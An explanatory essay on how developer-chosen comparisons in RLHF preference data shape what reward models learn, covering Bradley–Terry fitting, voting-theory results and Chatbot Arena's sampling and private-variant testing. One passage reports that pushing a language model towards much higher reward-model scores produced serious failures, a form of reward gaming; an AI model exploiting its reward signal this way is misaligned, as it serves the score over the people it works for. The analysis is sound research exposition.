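# Whether preference comparisons chosen by AI developers can reveal what a population wants

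## What are people asked when a developer collects their preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two or more responses is better. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. After initial training on a vast body of writing, it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect tens of thousands of these choices and train the model towards the kind of response that people chose.

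Annotators, the people who do the choosing, can pick only among the responses on their screens. Someone else usually chose those responses, and often the questions too. This makes it difficult to treat the resulting data as a record of what users in general, or the public of a whole country, want from AI systems.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant types, "My landlord is keeping my deposit, what can I do?" This message is the prompt. The developer's model writes two responses. Response A sets out firm steps, while response B first asks where the tenant lives. An annotator picks A. The dataset gains the prompt, both responses and one bit of information recording which response the annotator picked. The annotator might have preferred a draft letter to the landlord, but the model didn't write one, so the dataset doesn't record that preference. In *Preference Data*, a chapter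 of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert similarly notes that the winning response is often just the better of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

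P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator chooses A is one half. If A leads by ln 2 (about 0.69), then exp(−ln 2) is 1/2 and the chance is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fit the scores by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each choice the annotators made. At a gap of ln 2, the loss is 0.41 for a choice of A and 1.10 for a choice of B. If two annotators in three choose A, the average loss is lowest at that gap.

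The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Because all the scores lie on a single scale, the formula also gives probabilities for pairs nobody compared. If A scores ln 2 higher than B, and B scores ln 2 higher than C, then A scores 2 ln 2 higher than C, and the formula gives A a four in five chance of being preferred to C.

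In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person judges these responses. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar project at Anthropic. The researchers checked their reward models against choices held back from training. On helpfulness, the difference between two responses' scores predicted the annotators' choices very well. The researchers trusted the scores only for responses like those in the training data, and only for users whom their annotators represented well. When they trained the language model towards much higher scores, they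 found serious failures.

Developers no longer rely on preference data alone for this later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three methods in current use: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Developers now use preferences mostly to train style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

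### Who supplies the questions, the options and the answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(A, B | prompt) × Pr(choice | A, B, prompt)

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two candidate responses to it, and a label for the response the annotator prefers. The annotator's opinion affects only the label. The prompts and candidate responses determine the comparison distribution, which is how often people are shown each pair, regardless of how they answer. If a pair has probability zero in that distribution, the reward model learns nothing directly about which of the two responses people prefer, however strongly they feel.

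Two collections from 2022 show how much these factors can vary between developers. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI capped each user at 200 prompts, and annotators wrote others, mainly to train the first models. Customers joined from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The responses came from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions trained on example answers. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The annotators were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They followed OpenAI's written instructions, which prioritized helpfulness to the user when the rankings were for training. OpenAI paid for only one contractor's judgement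 on most comparisons, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Anthropic's collection, often called HH-RLHF for "helpful and harmless", gave annotators much more say over the prompts. They wrote messages on any topic they liked and at each turn chose one of two responses, with which the conversation then continued. But Anthropic set the task, asking annotators in one mode to seek help and choose the more helpful response, and in the other to provoke the model and choose the more harmful one. Anthropic also supplied every response. The first batch, of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, used a single model. For the second, a model wrote several responses, most often 16, and an early reward model selected which ones annotators saw. The third used models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week on the data so far, so annotators'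 earlier choices shaped their later options. The later batches also contained few or no comparisons on harm. The second had 52,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harm, and the third had 22,000 on helpfulness and none on harm.

Annotators who write their own prompts still don't control which responses they compare. If an annotator asks about abortion or tax and receives two equally evasive answers, they can only say which evasive answer is better.

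Much less is public about current practice. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent releases of human comparisons for language models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. For the most popular models, professional workers produce the data, typically under contract to a vendor, and the developer and vendor settle the instructions between themselves. Lambert's example of a smaller contract is worth around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers also want people to compare responses from the model being trained or a close relative, since comparisons of other models' responses help less. The options people see therefore depend even more on what the developer's current model tends to write. Some products also ask ordinary users to choose between two responses, though outsiders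 often cannot tell whether those choices are used for training or only for evaluation.

The label may no longer come from a person, either. An early step was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to judge harm against written principles. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the textbook, dates the wider change to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, the first that could generate and judge such data reliably. Machine labels were also cheaper and faster. The publisher Manning, in its edition of the book, describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. According to Lambert, nobody has published the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models, so it is unknown how far the replacement has gone at the leading companies. When a model supplies the label, the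 developer also controls the third factor, because it picks the judge and usually the principles, and the data can reveal a population's preferences only indirectly.

### What is asked, and who is asked

Two kinds of selection can distort what a dataset reveals about the target population, the people whose wishes it is meant to capture. The first is the selection of who answers. Anthropic at first recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk. When it vetted them, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It then kept the workers whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. Such a group may well differ from the public, a problem that survey researchers have long addressed with methods such as better recruitment and weighting.

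The developer's choice of questions also limits what the data can show, even with a perfect sample of people. If every adult in a country judged the same 10,000 pairs of responses, but the two responses in each pair were equally formal, the data would not show whether the population prefers formal responses.

An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues changed who was asked while keeping the same kind of questions. They hired a second group of annotators who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. This is decent evidence that the result did not depend on a few contractors' tastes. But the new annotators also judged OpenAI's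 models on prompts from OpenAI's customers, so the experiment could not show what preferences different questions would have revealed.

### Three meanings of "what a population wants"

Even with ideal data, "what a population wants" has no single meaning. Suppose 100 people compare a blunt response A with a cautious response B. Sixty prefer A and would each benefit by one point from getting it, while the other 40 prefer B and would each benefit by five points.

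If what a population wants is the majority's choice, then with two options it wants the one that more people prefer. With more than two, this idea naturally extends to the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons. There may not be one. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and giving each response a single score cannot reproduce all three results. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it has been compared only with the other options on the list, and a majority might have preferred a response that no model wrote.

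The second meaning is the option with the highest average utility, which is the mean benefit across people, counting how much each person cares. In the example, that option is B, which leads by (40 × 5 − 60 × 1)/100, or 1.4 points per person. This standard requires a common scale for different people's benefits, and people have long disputed whether one exists. It also requires knowing how strongly each person prefers an option, which a choice alone doesn't show. Anthropic's interface let annotators indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

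"What a population wants" may also mean the full range of people's preferences, including how strongly they hold them. For example, sixty people might mildly want bluntness while forty strongly want caution. Any single winner would then leave out part of what the population wants, and a developer who knew the full range might offer both styles.

All three also depend on the target distribution, which is the mix of prompts and pairs we average over. For example, people who like blunt answers about their code may not want blunt answers about a bereavement.

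### When a dataset claims to speak for a population

Developers often use preference data without claiming that it shows what a population wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule any answer they disagree with. In the second, they provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a medicine's dosage is right, or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, they hold authority, so their answers give the developer a reason to act because of who the annotators are, much as a legislature's vote does, even if the developer thinks the answers are mistaken.

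Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI tested applicants on their agreement with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off, and Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The label oversimplifies a little, since in the same passage they also name contractors and customers as influences and deny that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Coyne classifies HH-RLHF as evidence, because Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as reliance on the annotators' competence, which is different from treating them as a sample of the public.

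What counts as a fault in the data depends on the role the annotators' answers play. A company that wants its assistant to have a particular tone can choose its comparisons as narrowly as it likes, and the majority's opinion is irrelevant to the correct drug dosage. The data need to represent a population only when they serve as evidence of a community's preferences or when annotators exercise authority on its behalf. Coyne wants representative annotators in both cases, though people who are unusually good at judging what others think would also do for the first. To measure a community's views, Coyne would keep the share of people on each side, which is closest to the full spread of wishes. When annotators exercise authority, majority rule is the usual starting point, though fairness to a minority may require something else. A developer who screens annotators for agreement with itself and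 then presents the result as the public's choice mixes incompatible roles, and may appear to have handed over a responsibility that it has kept.

Coyne considers whether annotators can have any independent authority when the developer designs the whole process, and replies that a developer could keep its distance once the process is running, as governments do with the independent agencies they set up. That works better for the labels than for the questions. In HH-RLHF, the developer was still changing the options every week, long after the process had begun. Coyne also examines how annotators are selected and instructed, and how their answers are checked and combined, but not how the prompts and candidate responses are chosen.

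## What does a reward model learn from the pairs it is shown?

Developers usually show annotators some pairs of responses more often than others, and they have good reasons to do so. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a developer can choose pairs very unevenly and still recover the right scores, given enough data. Otherwise, the scores depend on which pairs the developer showed and how often, and a different selection can change which response scores highest even though nobody's preferences have changed.

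### When the selection of pairs does no harm

Suppose a population follows the formula exactly, with the gaps from the previous section, ln 2 between A and B and ln 2 between B and C. A developer collects 10,000 comparisons of A with B but only 100 of B with C. The smaller sample makes the estimate of the share who prefer B to C less precise but doesn't bias it, so with enough data the developer would still find both gaps. The developer could even leave out the A–C pair, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two.

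Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved the general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For each pair of responses, some share of the recorded choices favours one over the other. If a set of scores can reproduce all these shares through the Bradley–Terry formula, then the scores that minimise the loss predict the correct share for every pair in the data, no matter how often each pair appears.

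The data can show which of two responses people prefer when that pair was never compared, but only if the formula that turns scores into predictions also holds for that pair and a chain of comparisons links the two responses. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that the best-fitting scores are unique, apart from a constant added to all of them, only when the comparisons connect all the options. If annotators compare blunt responses only with other blunt ones, and cautious responses only with other cautious ones, we could add ten to every blunt response's score without changing the prediction for any pair in the data. The data therefore don't show which style people prefer. A neural network would still score both styles, but it would be extrapolating when it ranked one above the other.

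Economists have used a similar result since 1978, when Daniel McFadden studied how households choose where to live. A city has too many homes to list them all for each household. McFadden showed that a researcher can fit a logit model using the home each household chose and a sample of the homes it passed over. The logit model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among many options. If the sampling favours some homes, the researcher can correct for it using the known sampling probabilities. This method also works only if the logit model is true.

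Both results assume that the selection doesn't depend on what people would answer. If people who prefer A skip the A–B comparison more often than people who prefer B, the recorded share preferring A is too low before training begins. A similar problem arises if one group of annotators judges A–B and another judges B–C, since the two shares then describe different people.

The formula can also hold for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when a developer draws every winning response from a strong model and, independently, every losing response from a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model writes it than the weak one, so a response that the strong model writes twice as often scores ln 2. Training recovers these scores perfectly, but they describe the difference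 between two models. If the developer instead makes each winning response by editing the losing one, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit at all.

### Why developers look for informative pairs

Comparisons cost money, so a developer wants pairs that give the reward model as much information as possible. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities, margin and connectivity, that govern how much data the model needs.

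The margin of a pair is the gap between the two responses' true scores. A reward model puts two responses in the right order whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so wide gaps tolerate rough estimates. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs pin down the scores that matter later. Imagine two scoring functions that give almost the same gaps on the training pairs but very different gaps on the responses the developer cares about. Training would need a lot of data to tell them apart. If two such functions exist among those the reward model could learn, connectivity is low. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds for any positive k:

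accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with more data. Relying on margins half as wide quadruples the subtracted term, because k is squared, while doubling connectivity halves it.

In simulations with sixteen artificial items, the researchers varied which items served as losing responses. Connectivity fell when nearly all the losing items had very low scores or nearly all had high scores. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

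Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction-following. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy, while the one trained on HH-RLHF reached 74.0%. The two datasets had similar average margins, at 11.3 and 10.8, but HH-RLHF's connectivity to the test comparisons was little more than a third of UltraFeedback's, which they attribute to HH-RLHF's emphasis on safety. A third dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity and the smallest margins, and its model reached 78.4%. The study covers only four datasets, and its test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, not with people. Still, the results fit the theory, and they show that a pair is informative only in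 relation to some later use, which the developer usually chooses.

### When people's choices don't fit the formula

A population made up of people with different tastes need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes what training does in that case. Apart from a constant, the loss is a weighted sum of prediction errors:

loss = constant + sum over pairs of w × D(p, q)

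D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here w is the pair's frequency in the comparison distribution, p is the true share of people who prefer the first response, and q is the share the reward model predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse. If the true share is 90%, D is about 0.05 for a prediction of 78% and about 0.37 for a prediction of 50%.

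If some set of scores makes every D zero, the weights don't matter, because they all multiply zero. Otherwise, some errors will remain after training, and an error on a rare pair adds less to the training loss than the same error on a common one. The reward model therefore fits the common pairs more closely. A pair that never appears has a weight of zero, so the reward model can be completely wrong about it without increasing the loss.

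More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one population that followed the formula and another that didn't, and trained reward models on up to 131,072 comparisons from each. With the most data, the predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first population and 6.6 for the second. The scores were approaching the best available fit in both cases, but for the second population even that fit predicted the wrong shares.

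Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that the best-fitting scores also depend on which pairs the developer selects. They consider a developer who draws both responses from the same source, such as the current version of its model. Their Theorem 2 states that if the best-fitting scores mispredict the win rate in even one pair, then some other source that produces the same responses in different proportions leads to different scores. The proof uses the fact that the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate against responses from the source equal its observed one. If the source starts producing one response in a mispredicted pair more often, the old scores no longer match the other response's observed average win rate, so they have to change.

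The theorem guarantees that the scores change, but the change may be small. In some populations it is large enough to alter which response ranks first.

### A winner that depends on how often the loser appears

Suppose the tenant from the previous section gets a third candidate response. Besides A, with its firm steps, and B, with its question about location, there is now C, which just recommends a lawyer. People rank them as follows:

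- 45% rank them A, B, C
- 5% rank them B, A, C
- 40% rank them B, C, A
- 10% rank them A, C, B

A beats B by 55% to 45% and C by 60% to 40%, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 90% to 10%.

No set of scores can reproduce these three results. The formula gives A a score 0.20 higher than B's if 55% of people prefer A to B, and gives B a score 2.20 higher than C's if 90% prefer B to C. A's score would then be 2.40 higher than C's, which predicts that 92% of people prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

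Now let the developer show A–C and B–C each w times as often as A–B. For every comparison of A with B, A wins 0.55 + 0.60w comparisons on average, and B wins 0.45 + 0.90w. A and B face each other and C equally often, so if A had the higher score, the formula would predict more wins for A than for B, both head to head and against C. If B had the higher score, it would predict more wins for B. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. So whichever of the two wins more comparisons gets the higher score, and A comes first when

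0.55 + 0.60w > 0.45 + 0.90w

which simplifies to 0.10 > 0.30w, or w < 1/3. C always comes last.

With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, A wins 1,150 and B wins 1,350, so B comes first. If the developer keeps the 1,000 comparisons of A with B but collects only 200 of each pair involving C, A wins 670 and B wins 630, so A comes first, even though the same people would give the same answers in both cases.

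The table compares the true shares with what the best-fitting scores predict.

| Pair | True share | Predicted when all pairs are equally common | Predicted when pairs with C are a tenth as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% | 74% |

When pairs with C are rare, the scores predict the A–B result almost correctly but are less accurate on the other two pairs. When all three pairs are equally common, the scores predict the wrong winner between A and B but are closer on the other two. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the fit reflects a strong preference, here 90% for B over C, even if that means contradicting the majority on another pair.

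Suppose the developer's model writes A and B equally often, and the developer draws both responses in each pair from it. Then w is the frequency of C relative to either of the others, and at the threshold of one third, C makes up one seventh of all responses. If the model writes C more often than that, the reward model puts B first. Further training may then make the language model write C less often, since everyone ranks C below A or B. Once C falls below one seventh of the responses, a reward model trained on new comparisons would put A first. Anthropic's regular retraining during the last batch of HH-RLHF changed the mix of responses in this way, though nobody has shown that this changed which response a reward model put first. Munos and colleagues point out that each round of training shifts the data, so the old reward model no longer fits.

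B might still be the better choice, since 40% of people rank A last and only 10% rank B last. But the choice between them here depends on how often the developer's model recommends a lawyer, and none of the annotators chose that frequency.

### What equal sampling rewards

A developer might respond by showing every pair equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning their average share of wins against the options they are compared with. In the tenant example, B's Borda score is the average of 45% and 90%, or 67.5%. A's is 57.5% and C's is 25%. As with the threshold, the reason is that predicted wins have to match observed ones, and a higher reward score implies more predicted wins when every response is compared with the same alternatives equally often.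 The proof assumes uniformly random pairs, unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator is and what instruction they received. A reward model trained on both the helpfulness and the harm comparisons in HH-RLHF isn't given the instruction behind each comparison, so it averages over the two kinds of judgement just as it averages over people. The resulting ranking may not match average utility, because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one response to the other.

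Borda scores give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the tenant example, B comes first because 90% of people prefer it to C. If the people who rank the responses A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, B's share against C and its Borda score would both fall to 45%, and A would come first. A contractor who sees one pair at a time would rarely know enough to do this, but a group of users who wanted to promote a particular kind of answer might.

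Equal sampling also leaves the developer to decide which options are in the set. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three to two. Once green is added and each person compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so the reward model puts red first. Nobody changed their mind about red and blue. Red gains because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green. A developer could therefore change the winner by adding a response that has no chance of winning, even if every pair is equally common before and after.

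In an election, the ballot fixes the list of candidates. A language model, by contrast, can write a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect data, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field that cites earlier work by Dai and Fleisig on this point. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to compare every pair equally often until someone decides which responses count as options.

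### Majorities can lose even when the reward model could agree with them

The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently, but a real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They assumed that every annotator ranks every option, so every pair gets the same number of comparisons. They set two requirements for the reward model. If one ranking matches the majority preference on every pair, and some choice of weights produces that ranking, the model should produce it. If everyone prefers one option to another, the model should score the preferred option higher.

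Ge and colleagues prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can fail on both counts. Their proof uses three options and a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers the near-copy of the third option to the original, but the two are so similar that ranking them the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the loss. The larger differences between the three main options determine the weights, and with those weights the original scores higher than its near-copy.

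The tenant example shows that a majority can lose under equal sampling. Unanimous preferences are safer when each response's score is fitted separately. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that if one option beats another head to head and also has more wins and fewer losses against every other option, its fitted score is at least as high as the other's. Ge and colleagues showed that this guarantee can fail when responses share weights, which a reward model needs in order to score new responses.

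Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They prove that such populations exist, but not how common they are. The proof also holds the features fixed. If a developer trains the network that produces the features, it can learn to tell near-copies apart more easily, but differences that barely affect the loss will still have little influence on what it learns.

### A missing pair

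So far every pair has appeared in the data at least sometimes. The next case uses the three equal groups from the previous section, whose majorities form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

Suppose the developer never shows A with C. The best-fitting scores put A ln 2 above B, and B ln 2 above C. These scores reproduce both recorded shares exactly and imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, but the true figure is 33%.

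The developer cannot detect this from the data. The loss is as low as it can go, and the reward model would also do as well as possible on held-out comparisons of A with B and B with C. The population that follows the formula exactly, in which 80% do prefer A to C, gives the same answers as this one on those two pairs. A million more comparisons of those pairs would not distinguish the two populations, but a few dozen comparisons of A with C probably would.

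Which response comes first depends on which pair the developer leaves out. A comes first if A–C is missing, B if A–B is missing, and C if B–C is missing. A developer who knew the population's preferences could therefore make any of the three responses win by leaving out the right pair.

A comes first even if A–C comparisons are only slightly less common than the others, though its lead is then tiny. Suppose A–B and B–C are equally common and A–C appears w times as often as either. For each comparison of A with B, A wins 2/3 + w/3 comparisons on average and C wins 1/3 + 2w/3. A and C face the same opponents equally often, so by the earlier argument A scores higher than C whenever w is less than 1. B's score falls halfway between them. With equal sampling, all three scores are the same, which at least reflects that no response has a better claim than the others.

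### Would a model of pairs solve the problem?

These errors arise because the reward model gives each response a single score, which has to account for every comparison involving that response. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses at once and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It can learn that most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking.

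This deals with uneven sampling in principle. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every prediction error can be zero, so how often each pair appears doesn't affect what the model learns. In the tenant example, the preference model would learn 55%, 60% and 90% whether pairs with C were common or rare.

The developer still needs a rule for turning these shares into behaviour. Munos and colleagues train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that no other way beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this amounts to a voting rule called a maximal lottery. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would pick A for the tenant and blue for the five people choosing a colour, with or without green. For the three equal groups, it picks each response a third of the time.

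But the guarantee covers only pairs that can appear in the data. Suppose again that nobody in the population of three equal groups compares A with C. A preference model can then predict that any share of people prefer A to C without increasing its loss. If it predicts 80%, A beats both other responses, and the language model should always write A. If it predicts 33%, the language model should write each response a third of the time. People's answers don't favour either prediction, so the language model's behaviour depends on a guess. Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a language model prompted to choose between two responses, and then correcting it with human data. The guess about a missing pair would then come largely from that model's own preferences and what it extrapolates from other pairs.

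Most pairs are also usually missing from the data. A thousand responses to one prompt form 499,500 pairs, and annotators may see only one of them. Like a reward model, the preference model has to generalise from the pairs it has seen, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data its accuracy on a pair depends on how much data there is on similar pairs. They expect it to depend much less than a reward model on how the pairs are sampled. That seems plausible for pairs similar to those in the data, but their experiments don't test it. In a text-summarisation task, a large language model used as a judge picked the best version of their method over ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, since the two methods learn from different kinds of model, and they present the experiment only to show that the method can work in practice.

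Ge and colleagues instead keep a single score per response but change how training sets it. Their rule uses only which response in each pair has a majority and whether anyone disagrees, then ranks the responses from the top down, as far as the features allow. It satisfies both of their requirements, and once the majorities for two pairs are clear, showing one pair ten times as often as the other wouldn't change the ranking. But it requires the majority for every pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities from a sample, or working out each person's full ranking from a few answers, which again means using a formula to fill in comparisons that person wasn't asked about.

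## Has the choice of comparisons changed a real ranking?

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, provides a real test of the problems that the last section illustrated with invented populations. Visitors write the prompts, but the operator chooses which models to compare and how often. These choices have shifted some scores, mostly by small amounts, and can change which model ranks first when the top scores are nearly equal. Nobody has shown that they reordered the leaderboard as a whole.

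### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, or for "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The operator later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena. By June 2026, Arena claimed more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

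The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model, whereas a reward model has one score per response. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of decisive votes, and one with a 10-point lead just over 51%.

The operator has changed its rule for choosing models several times. At first it favoured pairs of similar strength, whose results were the least certain. Chiang and colleagues then designed a rule that favours the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and the uncertainty of that score, so visitors saw the leading models more often. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had made the chance "typically uniform", and it gave extra appearances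 for new and leading models as an example of a possible adjustment. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform default but drops the example, and mentions only adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. All three versions of the policy allow up to 80% of battles (Arena's term for comparisons) to include an unreleased model.

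All three also claim that Arena reweights the votes so that scores stay unbiased however it samples. At best, reweighting gives the scores that equal sampling would have given for the same list of models, and the operator still chooses that list.

Arena also added a new source of votes in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March, and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These battles start partway through a conversation and involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. It added terms to the formula to account for both biases.

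### Publishing the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Researchers at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, led the study. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and could publish only the best score. In battles sampled between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

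Choosing the best of several scores pushes the published score up even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and the luck of the votes gives each copy a measured score of either 1190 or 1210, with equal chances. A developer with one copy gets 1200 on average. A developer with two copies publishes 1190 only if both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average published score is

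1/4 × 1190 + 3/4 × 1210 = 1205

With five copies, the average is about 1209. Luck can add at most 10 points in this example, but real errors have no such limit. The expected gain therefore keeps growing with the number of copies, though more and more slowly.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out in its published reply that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. Each interval extended about 20 points either side of the score. With errors of that size, publishing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds a little over 20.

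The two sides disagree much more about how large the effect usually is. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten, but elsewhere in the same paper they give about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score's standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would on average score about 14 points too high.

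A developer would gain 100 points from ten variants only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone doesn't produce that much spread after thousands of votes, so the best variant would really be more popular with Arena's voters. Arena regards finding such a variant as a legitimate use of the site. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are selecting models that suit Arena's voters and prompts but are no better elsewhere. Meta's Llama 4 entry that spring gave them some grounds for this worry. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

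New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a model has 3,000 votes when its developer picks it and then collects another 3,000, the expected bias halves. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. Arena still lets developers test several variants if it has capacity, and says it has always offered this to everyone.

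### Unequal exposure and retired models

Singh and colleagues also measured how often visitors saw each developer's models. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles on its busiest day, while Reka, a small company, never got above 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Uneven sampling alone doesn't bias the scores as long as the formula fits. Singh and colleagues were more concerned about what developers could do with the data. A developer whose models appear often sees more of the prompts on which voters will judge its next model. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

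To test how much Arena data could help, they trained three versions of a small model, with none, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from Arena. Against the same rival model, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons on a set of difficult Arena prompts. Their results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show how much the same training would raise a score on the live site. The experiment does show that a model can improve a great deal on prompts like Arena's without improving on a broader test.

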